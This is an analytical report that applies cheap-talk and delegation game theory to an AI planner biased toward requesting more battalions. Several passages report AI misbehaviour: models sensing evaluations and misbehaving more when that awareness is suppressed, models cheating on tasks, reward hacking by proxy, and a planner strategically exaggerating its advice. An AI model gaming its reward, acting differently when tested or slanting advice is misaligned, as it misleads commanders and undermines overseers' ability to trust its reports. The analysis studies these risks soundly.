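# Cheap talk and credence goods when a military adviser's interests diverge

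## Advice that a commander cannot check

Sender–receiver models in game theory describe one party who knows something and another who has to act on it, when the two want different things. Related work in economics, on credence goods, deals with sellers such as car mechanics, who diagnose the fault and then sell the repair. Both can describe an AI system (the planner) that recommends a military course of action to an officer (the commander) who has no good way of checking it. Almost nobody built these models with military AI in mind, so a proof about advisers in general applies to a planner only as far as the two situations match.

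Suppose a planner recommends attacking a town with nine battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each. The commander sends nine, the defenders give way within two days, and losses are light. Five battalions might have achieved the same result, or they might have stalled at the first bridge. Nobody can tell which, because the attack was never tried with five. The other four battalions may have been unnecessary, and they could not be used elsewhere on the front during the attack.

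### The battalion example

In these models, the planner is the sender and the commander is the receiver. The state is what the planner knows and the commander does not, which here is the size of force the mission needs. The planner sends a message about the state, the commander reads it and chooses an action, and the action and the state together determine how well each does.

The force needed is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10 battalions. Economists usually rescale such a range to run from 0 to 1, so one battalion becomes 0.1. On this scale, s is the force needed and a is the force sent. The commander's loss is the squared error, (a − s)². The planner's loss is (a − s − b)², where the bias b is how much more force the planner wants sent than the commander would want if she knew s. With b = 0.1, the planner always wants one battalion more than the mission needs.

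If the town needed five battalions, the commander's loss from sending nine was (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. The loss from sending six would have been 0.01. Because the error is squared, being off by four battalions is sixteen times as bad as being off by one.

A commander with no adviser does best by sending five battalions, the middle of the range. Her expected loss, the squared error averaged over all states, is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical miss of 2.9 battalions. If she knew the state, her expected loss would be zero. The value of any advice is how much it reduces her expected loss from 1/12 towards zero.

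This simple set-up keeps the conflict over b but leaves out a good deal else. A real commander would usually rather have two battalions too many than two too few, but the two errors are equally bad for her under the formula. She would also have her own staff's estimate, and a planner would not know the state exactly.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side gains by changing only its own. Honest reporting and full trust are not an equilibrium when the planner wants more troops than the mission needs. Suppose the mission needs five battalions but the planner wants six. If the commander sends whatever the planner reports, the planner gains by reporting six. If the commander anticipates this and subtracts one battalion from every report, the planner still has no reason to be honest, because it now does best by reporting seven. The planner can still convey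 some information by reporting rough ranges instead of exact figures.

Words like "wants" are shorthand. The algebra requires only that a planner's recommendations shift as if it were minimising a loss of this form, and training could produce that shift even if the planner has no real desires. For instance, if developers trained a planner on the decisions of commanders who habitually reduced its figures, the training could push those figures up.

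The commander in the models is also idealised, because she discounts biased advice by exactly the right amount, and real officers may not. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, points to many cases of automation bias, in which people keep trusting a generally reliable system even though they know it sometimes fails. He adopts the conclusion of the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention.

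### Cheap talk, evidence and fixed rules

Advice is cheap talk when the adviser loses nothing by giving it, nobody is bound by it, and nobody can verify it. "Send nine battalions" is an example. Economists distinguish cheap talk from two other forms of communication, which lead to very different results.

In a disclosure model, the sender holds evidence that the receiver can check, and can withhold it but not forge it. Suppose the planner could attach proof of the force needed, and the commander knew it had the proof. Whatever number of battalions she sends when no proof arrives, a planner facing a larger need does better by showing the proof, because silence would leave it even further short of what it wants. Only planners whose need is at or below that number therefore stay silent. A commander who works this out sends fewer battalions in response to silence, which gives more planners a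 reason to show their proof. This continues until silence brings no battalions at all, at which point the commander learns the state in every case, even though the planner is as biased as before.

The other form is what economists call commitment, in which the sender fixes a reporting rule before learning the state, the receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it. Suppose a planner must report "large" when the mission needs more than five battalions and "small" otherwise. The commander sends 7.5 battalions after "large" and 2.5 after "small" (the model allows half battalions), and her expected loss falls to a quarter of what it was, about 0.021. Without the rule, a planner with a bias of one battalion wants 5.8 battalions for a mission that needs 4.8. If the commander still responded to the reports in the same way, the planner would falsely report "large", because 7.5 is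 closer to 5.8 than 2.5 is. She therefore can no longer rely on the reports to mean what they meant under the rule.

An AI planner's parameters can stay the same from one mission to the next, but this is not enough for commitment, because the commander must also know the rule the planner follows. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why the commander cannot know it. Engineers can trace the explicit logic of conventional software, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from data. That behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of numerical parameters, so nobody can tell from the code what the system will do.

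A commander who cannot read an adviser's reporting rule can try to infer it from tests, but the rule inferred may not be the one that operates in the field. CNAS reports that in some evaluations for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the newer model associated with this awareness, it became more likely to misbehave.

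Hill and Blair, both US Army War College graduates or faculty, warn in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that an AI system can give a plausible explanation of its recommendation that has little to do with the computation behind it, and that officers may be unable to tell a valid explanation from an invented one. In this report's terms, such an explanation is more cheap talk and does not turn the advice into evidence. Parts of a planner's output do count as disclosure, because the commander's staff can check them. For example, the staff can count forty vehicles in a satellite photograph, but they cannot check the planner's inference from those vehicles to nine battalions.

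A commander could refuse any plan her staff cannot follow. Hill and Blair think this would be a mistake, because the most creative plans will also be the hardest to understand. Their historical case is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he cut loose from his supply lines and took the city, though William Tecumseh Sherman, a capable general, had predicted defeat. Their evidence that machines will produce plans of this quality is weaker than the Vicksburg story suggests, because it comes from board games and a computer game, where the rules are known and there is a clear winner. Even so, a commander given a strange plan would struggle to tell whether it was brilliant, mistaken or slanted.

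### Why a campaign plan resembles a car repair

Economists sort goods by the moment at which a buyer can judge them. With a search good she can do it before she pays: a quartermaster can inspect a pair of boots. With an experience good she finds out by using it, as when a truck turns out to break down in the cold. With a credence good she may never find out. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, trace this last category to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni and illustrate it with a car's leaking cooler. Sometimes a new gasket is enough, and sometimes the whole cooler has to go. If the mechanic replaces the cooler when the gasket would have done, the owner drives away in a car that works, exactly as she would have if the cooler had really been finished. She has paid for overtreatment, more service than she needed, and nothing about the car tells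 her so. (Undertreatment, too little service, at least tends to start leaking again.)

A successful mission reveals little about whether the planner asked for too many battalions. In the shared example, the commander at first thinks the mission needs anywhere from 0 to 10 battalions, with an average of 5. The example assumes that a mission succeeds whenever the force sent is at least the force needed, and it ignores anything she may have inferred from the planner's message. If she sends nine battalions and they succeed, she learns only that the need was between 0 and 9, with an average of 4.5. A failure with nine would have been far more informative, since it would have put the need between 9 and 10. A planner that always asks for too much will therefore build up a run of successes that contains hardly any evidence against it.

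Military advice is in one respect harder to judge than a repair shop's, because even failure is ambiguous in war. Pfaff observes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations, and that people can still dispute a plan's merit after the event. He contrasts this with a system that identifies enemy vehicles, where somebody can in principle go and look. By that standard, a campaign plan is a credence good, while vehicle recognition is close to an experience good.

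Military advice is a credence good only to a degree. Captured records may eventually show how many defenders held the town, and staff officers can check whether a plan's fuel estimates were right. These checks reduce what the commander must take on trust, but they do not settle what the defenders would have done if they had seen five battalions coming.

### Where a planner's bias might come from

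An AI planner has no income, so it lacks a mechanic's motive for padding a repair, and any bias would most likely come from its training. Developers increasingly train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for completing a task and strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. The reward has to be based on something that people or software can measure, which is often only a proxy for what the developers want.

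CNAS describes two experiments in which a system learned to pursue a proxy instead of the intended aim. In one, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the approval of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, an agent learned to run an obstacle course to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. The reward was faulty in the first experiment but correct in the second, where training had never forced the agent to distinguish the coin from the direction.

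A proxy could easily produce the bias in the battalion example. Suppose developers score a planner on simulated missions won and deduct nothing for the troops it uses. An extra battalion could then raise the score but never lower it, so training would favour large requests. If the score deducted heavily for transport costs, training could favour small requests instead. No source documents a fielded planner with either fault. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises the same worry about targeting, where a system learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

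Armed forces have done this to themselves without AI. In Vietnam, where captured ground meant little, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara came to measure progress by the count of enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that units inflated the count to please their superiors. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

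There is strong evidence that current AI systems chase proxies in general, but only weak evidence that they do so in this particular use. In July, CNAS (2026) summarised findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, that at least one in six successful completions by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. Neither finding covered force requests. *Off Target* concedes that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment, and that little research exists on whether a military setting makes it more or less likely. A commander in 2026 would not know the size of the adviser's bias, b, or even its sign, so formal models in which she knows both assume she has more information than she does.

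### Use and rules in 2026

AI systems already present options to American commanders. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that every Marine Corps command can now use it under an agreement of 1 October. Defense officials say Maven helped them find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that an Army corps had earlier used Maven to let 20 people do the targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

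These figures measure the speed and volume of targeting. They don't address decisions such as how large a force to send, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the role of AI in military decisions beyond targeting "untapped". The Pentagon plans to expand that role. The Department of War (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued an AI strategy on 9 January that lists Agent Network as one of seven priority projects. The project is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk, a trade news site, dates its launch to 25 June. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within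 seconds", while commanders stay in charge of every decision. This is almost exactly the sender–receiver arrangement, and leaving the decision to commanders does not determine how much they can learn from the advice.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that rank courses of action for a commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it leaves them out on the presumption that they preserve human judgment. They consider this presumption flawed because the system has shaped the choice before the human sees it. Congress has taken a small step toward filling the gap by requiring the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

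In its January strategy, the Department of War tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and asks for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. That may well be right against a fast-moving rival, but it also means that the model behind a commander's planner could be replaced before she has seen much of how it behaves.

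The Pentagon did call for verification and real-time monitoring in older guidance, a 2021 memo that set out six tenets for responsible AI, but the tenets are not binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once in use.

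## A planner known to want a larger force

In the simplest case to analyse, the planner always wants a force larger than the mission needs by an amount b. The commander knows b exactly, and the planner knows that she does. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of a conflict of interest.

Crawford and Sobel solved the general sender-receiver problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true state. Economists call this division a partition. The battalion example adapts the version that most later papers use, in which every state is equally likely and both sides have squared-error losses.

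### Why exact figures fail

Because the planner has an incentive to inflate any figure the commander believes, no code can convey the exact need either. If the commander could work out the true number from each message, the planner would send the message for a larger need. Relabelling the messages does not help, because the planner cares about the force they bring, not their wording.

An exception arises when needs can take only a few widely spaced values. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides, Wolitzky (2024) works through a case with only four possible states, equivalent here to needs of 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 battalions. A planner with a bias of about 1.9 battalions will report a need of 0 as 2.5, which is only 0.6 more than it wants. With a bias of 1 battalion, the smallest available lie would overshoot by 1.5. That is worse for the planner than the shortfall of 1 from telling the truth, so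 full honesty is an equilibrium. If needs vary continuously, making the planner round its figures does not have the same effect. A planner with a bias of 0.4 that faces a need of 5.4 wants 5.8, so it will round up to 6 instead of down to 5.

### Deriving the ranges

The planner can credibly report a range even when it can't credibly report an exact figure, because misreporting the range would change the commander's estimate by a large amount. Suppose two neighbouring ranges meet at a boundary t, and the mission needs exactly t. If the planner reports the lower range, the commander sends the midpoint of that range, which is less than the planner wants. If it reports the upper range, she sends the midpoint of that one. If the planner strictly preferred one of these forces, it would also report that range for needs slightly on the other side of t, and t would no longer be the boundary. The two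 midpoints must therefore be equally far from t + b, the force the planner wants.

Let the lower range have length L and the upper range length U. The lower midpoint, t − L/2, falls short of t + b by L/2 + b. The upper midpoint, t + U/2, exceeds it by U/2 − b. Setting these equal gives

U = L + 4b

so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L₁, the lengths add up to NL₁ + 2bN(N − 1). They have to fill the whole scale from 0 to 1, which means that

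L₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

Every range must have positive length, which limits the number of ranges, N. The largest possible N is the smallest whole number at or above −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b).

For a bias of 1.2 battalions, b is 0.12 and the expression comes to 1.6, so there are at most two ranges. The lower one has length 0.26. The planner can convey only whether the need is below or above 2.6 battalions, and the commander sends 1.3 battalions if it is below and 6.3 if it is above. When the need is exactly 2.6, the planner wants 3.8, which differs from each of those amounts by 2.5.

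A request for nine battalions from this planner gives the commander the same information as a request for seven or four. She concludes that the need is above 2.6 and sends 6.3, which protects her if the planner is exaggerating. But if the mission really needs nine, nothing the planner says will persuade her to send that many. She ends up 2.7 battalions short because of the planner's incentive to exaggerate, even though this request was accurate.

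Low requests are more precise than high ones. After "below 2.6" her typical miss is about 0.75 battalions, and after "above 2.6" it is about 2.1. A planner that wants extra troops seldom gains by pretending that a mission is small, so she can take a small request almost literally. Such a planner would rather make a large request, and when the need is fairly small, only the risk of getting far more troops than even it wants stops it. The upper range has to be wide to create that risk. The pattern reverses for a planner that wants too few troops. With a downward bias of 1.2 battalions, the boundary is 7.4 and large requests are more precise.

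### What the bias costs

Within a range of length L, the commander's squared error averages L²/12, and the need falls in that range with probability L. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over all the ranges. Putting in the lengths gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is what she would lose with N equal ranges, and the other term is the extra loss from the ranges being unequal. At b = 0.12 the two terms are 0.0208 and 0.0144, for a total of 0.0352. She would also lose 0.0208 if the planner were bound by a fixed rule to say "large" above five battalions and "small" below. She loses the remaining 0.0144 because this planner is free to depart from such a rule.

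*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for language models, calculates the ranges for four sizes of bias. The ranges below are in battalions, and the losses come from the formula above.

| Bias (battalions) | Number of ranges | Boundaries (battalions) | Expected loss | Typical miss (battalions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.9, 3.3, 5.1, 7.4 | 0.0033 | 0.6 |
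| 0.4 | 4 | 0.1, 1.8, 5.1 | 0.0132 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.1, 3.5 | 0.0263 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.0352 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 2.9 |

The loss of precision is much larger than the bias that causes it. A planner that wants only a tenth of a battalion too much leaves the commander with a typical miss of more than half a battalion. When b is small, the expected loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias only halves the loss. The number of ranges can also be a poor guide to precision. With a bias of 0.8 battalions there are three ranges, but the lowest covers only needs below about 0.13 of a battalion. Merging it with the next range and adjusting the remaining boundary would raise the loss only from 0.0263 to 0.0272.

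At a bias of 2.5 battalions, a quarter of the scale, the lower of two ranges would have length zero. At this bias or any larger one, nothing the planner reports can improve the commander's decision, even though both still want more troops for a mission that needs more.

In every equilibrium the commander's estimates are right on average, so she sends an average of five battalions, as she would with no adviser. The loss therefore doesn't come from sending too many troops overall. The planner's bias gets it no larger a force on average, and the planner also suffers from the lost accuracy, because its expected loss equals the commander's plus b². Before the state is known, both therefore prefer more ranges to fewer.

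### Babbling

Whatever the size of the bias, there is also an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which advice is worthless. The commander ignores the planner's messages because they have no connection with the need, and the planner loses nothing by sending such messages because the commander ignores them. She sends five battalions every time, as she would with no adviser.

Crawford and Sobel suggested that the two sides would naturally settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel, which asks whether a planner facing the smallest possible need would want to prove it if it could. In the battalion example, that planner's mission needs no troops, but with a bias of 1.2 it wants 1.2 battalions. Proof would get it none. Under babbling it gets five battalions, which is 3.8 too many, so it would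 rather prove its need. In the two-range equilibrium it gets 1.3 battalions, almost exactly what it wants, so it has no reason to offer proof. Only this equilibrium, which has the most ranges possible in the example, meets the condition.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the planner and the commander already agree on what each message means. No such agreement exists when an officer first uses a new system. If she starts by treating its output as noise, the model doesn't guarantee that they will ever reach the better equilibrium.

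A good staff does not necessarily help either. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Ishida and Shimizu that a receiver who already has sufficiently accurate information can make informative advice impossible, even when the sender's preferences are close to hers. This is probably because she then responds only a little to any message, so the planner can exaggerate with little risk of getting a larger force than even the planner wants, the risk that had kept the planner honest about the range.

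### Credulous and calibrated commanders

The losses in the table are for a commander who knows the planner's bias and discounts for it correctly. A credulous commander sends whatever the planner asks for. A planner with a bias of 1.2 will ask her for 1.2 battalions more than the mission needs, up to the maximum of ten. She sends about 1.1 battalions too many on average, and her expected loss is 0.013.

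That is well under half of the 0.035 that the sceptical commander loses. The credulous commander always errs in the same direction, but her force still rises and falls with the true need, whereas the sceptic chooses between only two sizes of force. The credulous commander has in effect handed over the decision, which can be the better arrangement when the bias is small. But her expected loss grows with the bias, and at five battalions it is 0.167, twice what she would lose with no adviser. The sceptic can never do worse than having no adviser, because she can always ignore what she hears.

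Another kind of commander has learned from past cases how the planner's figures relate to the truth. If the planner has always added 1.2 battalions, she subtracts 1.2 and sends the right force. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would not help the planner against such a listener. If she corrects for whatever pattern it follows, exaggeration gains it nothing, and coarse ranges only add error to a force that is already b below what it wants. Its best policy is to reveal the state, as the language models in their tests roughly did by reporting the state plus their bias.

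Past missions rarely provide such cases, because it is hard to tell from a run of successes how large a force each mission needed. Even a well-measured correction could be wrong for a new model.

### A planner that always wants more

A planner with a fixed bias still wants fewer troops for a smaller mission. But a planner scored only on victories could want as many troops as it can get, whatever the size of the mission.

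The planner's advice about a single front is useless to the commander. If one message led her to send six battalions and another led her to send four, the planner would always send the first. All the messages it uses must therefore lead to the same force, and since the commander is right on average, that force is five battalions. The planner can still convey information that doesn't change her choice. For example, it could truthfully report whether the need lies between 2.5 and 7.5 battalions or outside that range, because she would send five either way.

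The planner becomes useful again when there are two fronts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) proved in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that an expert whose preferences do not depend on the state can always make some credible comparison when the state has two or more dimensions. Suppose the north and the south each independently need anywhere from 0 to 10 battalions, and the planner wants the largest total. It reports only which front needs more. The commander then expects that front to need 6.7 battalions and the other 3.3, and sends those forces. The total is ten whichever front the planner names, so the planner gains nothing by lying. The commander's expected loss on each front falls from 0.083 to 0.056.

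The planner can also report the exact difference between the two needs. Whatever the difference, the expected total is still ten, so the planner still has no reason to lie. The decision-maker's loss on each front falls to 0.042, half of what it was without advice. She still cannot learn whether both fronts need more than she expected or both need less, so the planner can help her divide an army between the two fronts but not decide how large an army to raise.

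A planner that favours one front can still compare the two fronts' needs, but the comparison is lopsided. Suppose training has made a battalion in the north worth four times as much to the planner as one in the south. If asked which front needs more, it would always name the north. But it can truthfully report whether the south's need exceeds 3.2 battalions plus 0.36 times the north's need. If it says yes, the commander's best estimates are 4.4 battalions for the north and 7.4 for the south. If it says no, they are 5.6 and 2.6. Counting each northern battalion as four, both pairs total 25, so the planner is again indifferent between the two answers.

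Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof shows that a suitable question always exists. All the combinations of northern and southern need can be drawn as a square, with a straight line through its centre. The planner reports which side of the line the true combination lies on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two messages, so if the planner preferred one message at the start, it prefers the other at the end. At some angle in between, it must have no preference.

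Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such an adviser can also gain credibility by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. Their example is a think tank advising a lawmaker, but its numbers also fit a planner that values a full assault at 2, a raid at 1 and staying put at 0. Either the assault or the raid is the right plan, with equal probability, and the commander will act on a plan only if she is at least three-quarters sure of it. If she always followed the planner's advice, it would recommend the assault every time.

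In the equilibrium they construct, the planner recommends the assault whenever it is right and also in a third of the cases where the raid is right. After hearing "assault", the commander is exactly three-quarters sure that it is right, and she carries it out half the time. An assault is worth 2 to the planner, so recommending one is worth 1 on average, the same as a raid that she is certain to carry out. The planner is therefore indifferent between the two recommendations and willing to mix them in this way. After "assault", the commander does no better on average by attacking than by staying put, so she benefits only from recommendations to raid, which she can trust completely.

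These equilibria depend on the planner being exactly indifferent, and economists dispute how seriously to take them. If the planner in the equal-weight example values a northern battalion even slightly more than a southern one, it will name the north every time, whatever the needs are. Diehl and Kuzmics prove in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) that none of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative equilibria survives if the receiver is even slightly unsure of the sender's preferences in this way. The messages would then reflect the planner's tastes rather than the state of the fronts.

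Chakraborty and Harbaugh had offered a partial defence, showing that some informative communication survives if the expert has fewer possible sets of preferences than there are dimensions, or if one set is overwhelmingly likely. A planner that cares even a little about putting battalions where the mission needs them would also be more credible, because it would have a reason to name the needier front truthfully when the totals are equal. Still, a commander should expect at least slight uncertainty about a neural network's preferences. The two-front result gives her a reason to ask for comparisons before totals, but it does not guarantee that the comparisons are honest.

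### When lying has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie to the model with a fixed bias. The penalty may come from a random audit, the effort of falsifying figures or an aversion to lying. In the main example, a planner that claims r when the need is s incurs a penalty of k(r − s)², where k sets the penalty's weight. With k = 0.25, claiming two battalions too many hurts the planner as much as getting a force one battalion away from the one it wants.

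The planner still exaggerates, but its exaggerations now carry information. Over most of the scale each need gets its own inflated claim, and the commander works backwards from the claim to the need. She sends exactly the right force, so the planner is always b short of what it wants and would gain from claiming slightly more. It stops where that gain equals the extra penalty. Written as a condition on how fast claims rise with the need, this is

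r′ = b / (k(r − s))

If a mission that needs nothing gets a claim of zero, the solution is

s = r − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kr/b))

With a bias of 1.2 battalions and k = 0.25, a claim of nine battalions corresponds to a need of 4.9. A commander who understands the planner therefore correctly reads "send nine" as "send five". The planner gains nothing from the exaggeration and still incurs the penalty for it. But it cannot stop exaggerating on its own, because if it honestly asked for five, she would conclude that the mission needed far fewer.

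Because the scale stops at ten, the planner in this example claims ten for every need above about 5.6, and the commander responds with 7.8. She can infer smaller needs exactly, whereas in the cheap-talk case even small needs were conveyed with some error. Her expected loss is about 0.007, a fifth of what it was without a penalty for lying. If the penalty is four times as large, with k = 1, the planner claims ten only for needs above about 8.3, and the loss drops below 0.0004. Penalties also keep advice useful at larger biases. Without a penalty, advice becomes useless at a bias of 2.5 battalions, but with k = 0.25 the planner still conveys some information at any bias below 5.

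Kartik shows that credulous listeners can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the commander takes the planner's figure at face value. A wild exaggeration would then risk bringing far more troops than even the planner wants. This risk restrains the planner much as a k of 0.25 would, although the planner now loses least by claiming the force it wants, not by telling the truth. Sceptical commanders get more informative reports because some commanders are credulous, but the credulous ones send too many troops.

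For an AI planner, a penalty matters only if it shapes the planner's output, and the obvious place to impose one is in training. Developers who build a simulated war can know how many battalions each mission needs, so they can deduct points for a misstated figure, which no commander could do in the field. This applies Kartik's model to a case he did not test. There is evidence that some models behave differently when they suspect a test, so a planner trained this way might report less carefully in a real war.

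## Handing the planner the decision instead of asking its advice

At a bias of 1.2 battalions, the credulous commander does better than the sceptic because she in effect lets the planner decide. Economists call this delegation and have worked out when it makes sense to do it on purpose.

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that the less informed party does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. Advice loses information because a biased adviser has to be vague to be believed. If she delegates, the adviser uses everything he knows, and the only drawback is that his decision reflects his bias.

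### Four ways to use the same planner

A planner with full control sends s + b whatever the need, so the commander's error is always b and her expected loss is b². At a bias of 1.2 battalions, her expected loss is 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 if she asks for advice. A smaller bias makes advice more precise, but it reduces the loss under delegation by a larger proportion. At a bias of 0.4 battalions, her expected loss with advice is about eight times her loss with delegation.

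Once the planner's bias reaches 2.5 battalions, the planner's advice is worthless to the commander. Fully delegating the decision to the planner is still better than having no adviser until the bias reaches 2.9 battalions, which is the typical error of a commander who decides alone.

She can improve on full delegation by capping the force the planner may send. The best cap is 8.8 battalions for a bias of 1.2, 7.5 for a bias of 2.5 and 6 for a bias of 4.

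| Arrangement | Expected loss, bias 1.2 | Typical miss, bias 1.2 (battalions) | Expected loss, bias 2.5 | Expected loss, bias 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.0833 | 2.9 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Advice | 0.0352 | 1.9 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Full delegation | 0.0144 | 1.2 | 0.0625 | 0.1600 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0121 | 1.1 | 0.0417 | 0.0747 |

The figures for full delegation assume the planner can send more than ten battalions. If only ten exist, the loss from full delegation at a bias of 1.2 is 0.0132, the same as the credulous commander's, so the cap of 8.8 improves on it only slightly.

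Whether a given bias is small depends on how much the commander already knows. Suppose her staff can establish that the mission needs between four and six battalions. If she sends five, she will be off by at most one battalion, while the planner would be off by 1.2 every time, so she should decide for herself. Asking for advice would not help either, because the bias is now more than half the width of the range.

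Delegation also reduces the commander's worst possible shortage. Under advice, she is 3.7 battalions short if the mission needs ten and she sends 6.3. Under the cap of 8.8, the error is never more than 1.2 battalions in either direction, and there is a shortage only when the mission needs more than 8.8. A commander who fears a shortage more than a surplus should therefore find delegation more attractive than it looks when judged by squared error. However, delegation uses more troops. The capped planner sends 5.9 battalions on average, compared with five under advice, so ten fronts run this way would need about nine more battalions in total.

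### Where the cap comes from

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, trace the study of such limits to Holmström in 1980, and cite Melumad and Shibano's work of 1991 for the version with squared errors. For the battalion example, let c be the largest force the planner may send. When the need is at most c − b, the planner sends what it wants and the error is b. When the need is larger, it sends c. Averaging the squared error over all needs gives

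expected loss = b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

Asking what the commander would do if she saw the planner choose the cap gives the same answer. A planner with a bias of 1.2 chooses the cap of 8.8 battalions whenever the need is above 7.6. The commander then knows only that the need lies between 7.6 and 10, so she would send the midpoint, 8.8. If the cap were higher, she would send too many troops on average whenever the planner chose it. The cap falls as the bias grows. Once it reaches five battalions, the planner sends five every time, as the commander would have done without the planner.

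He and colleagues cite a proof by Kováč and Mylovanov that, for beliefs as regular as those in this example, no other rule does better than a simple interval. That includes menus that leave out some of the middle sizes and rules that use a lottery.

The cap depends on her belief that all needs from 0 to 10 are equally likely, which she may have no basis for in a new war. He and colleagues therefore drop this assumption and look for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst possible state. They find that, for any bias up to half the scale, no fixed set of permitted forces can bring the worst-case loss below b². The cap of 8.8 also leaves that loss at b², so imposing it doesn't change the worst case.

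A lottery can help when the bias is large. If the planner wants five battalions too many, the commander can fix the force at 2.5 battalions with probability one-third and otherwise let the planner choose between five and ten. The fixed force limits her losses when the need is small, and the planner's choice limits them when the need is large. Her worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. At a bias of 1.2, even the best lottery reduces her worst-case loss by less than a thousandth.

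### A promise not to overrule

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, point out that delegation in this sense requires the principal to give up her freedom to intervene. That promise is hard to keep. When the planner sends 6.2 battalions, a commander who knows its bias can tell that the mission needs five, and she would like to change the order. If the planner expects this, it inflates its choice, and the commander again gets only vague advice. She has no wish to intervene only when the planner chooses the cap.

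Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The battalion example suggests why. Suppose that the front keeps a standing force of five battalions if the commander rejects a proposal. The mission needs six, and the planner proposes the 7.2 it wants. She infers the need from the proposal, sees that five would be one battalion short and 7.2 would be 1.2 too many, and rejects it. A planner that anticipates this proposes 7.5 instead, so she infers a need of 6.3 and accepts. She ends up with a larger force than if she had delegated, and she can no longer reliably infer the need from the planner's proposals.

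Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should delegate to an intermediary. Suppose the planner has a bias of three battalions, which makes its advice worthless and full delegation worse than having no adviser. The commander could give the decision to a staff officer who wants 1.5 battalions more than she does. The planner's bias relative to him is only 1.5, so it can credibly tell him which of two ranges the need falls in. Her expected loss drops from 0.083 to 0.066, even though the officer always adds 1.5 battalions. A cap of seven battalions would reduce the loss further, to 0.054, so such an officer is mainly useful where nobody can enforce a cap.

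### Formal and real authority

A commander may have delegated a decision without meaning to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects and may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the principal learns, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns, she approves his proposal, because anything she picked blindly would probably be worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

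Let E be the probability that the principal finds out and e the probability that the agent does. Her best project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

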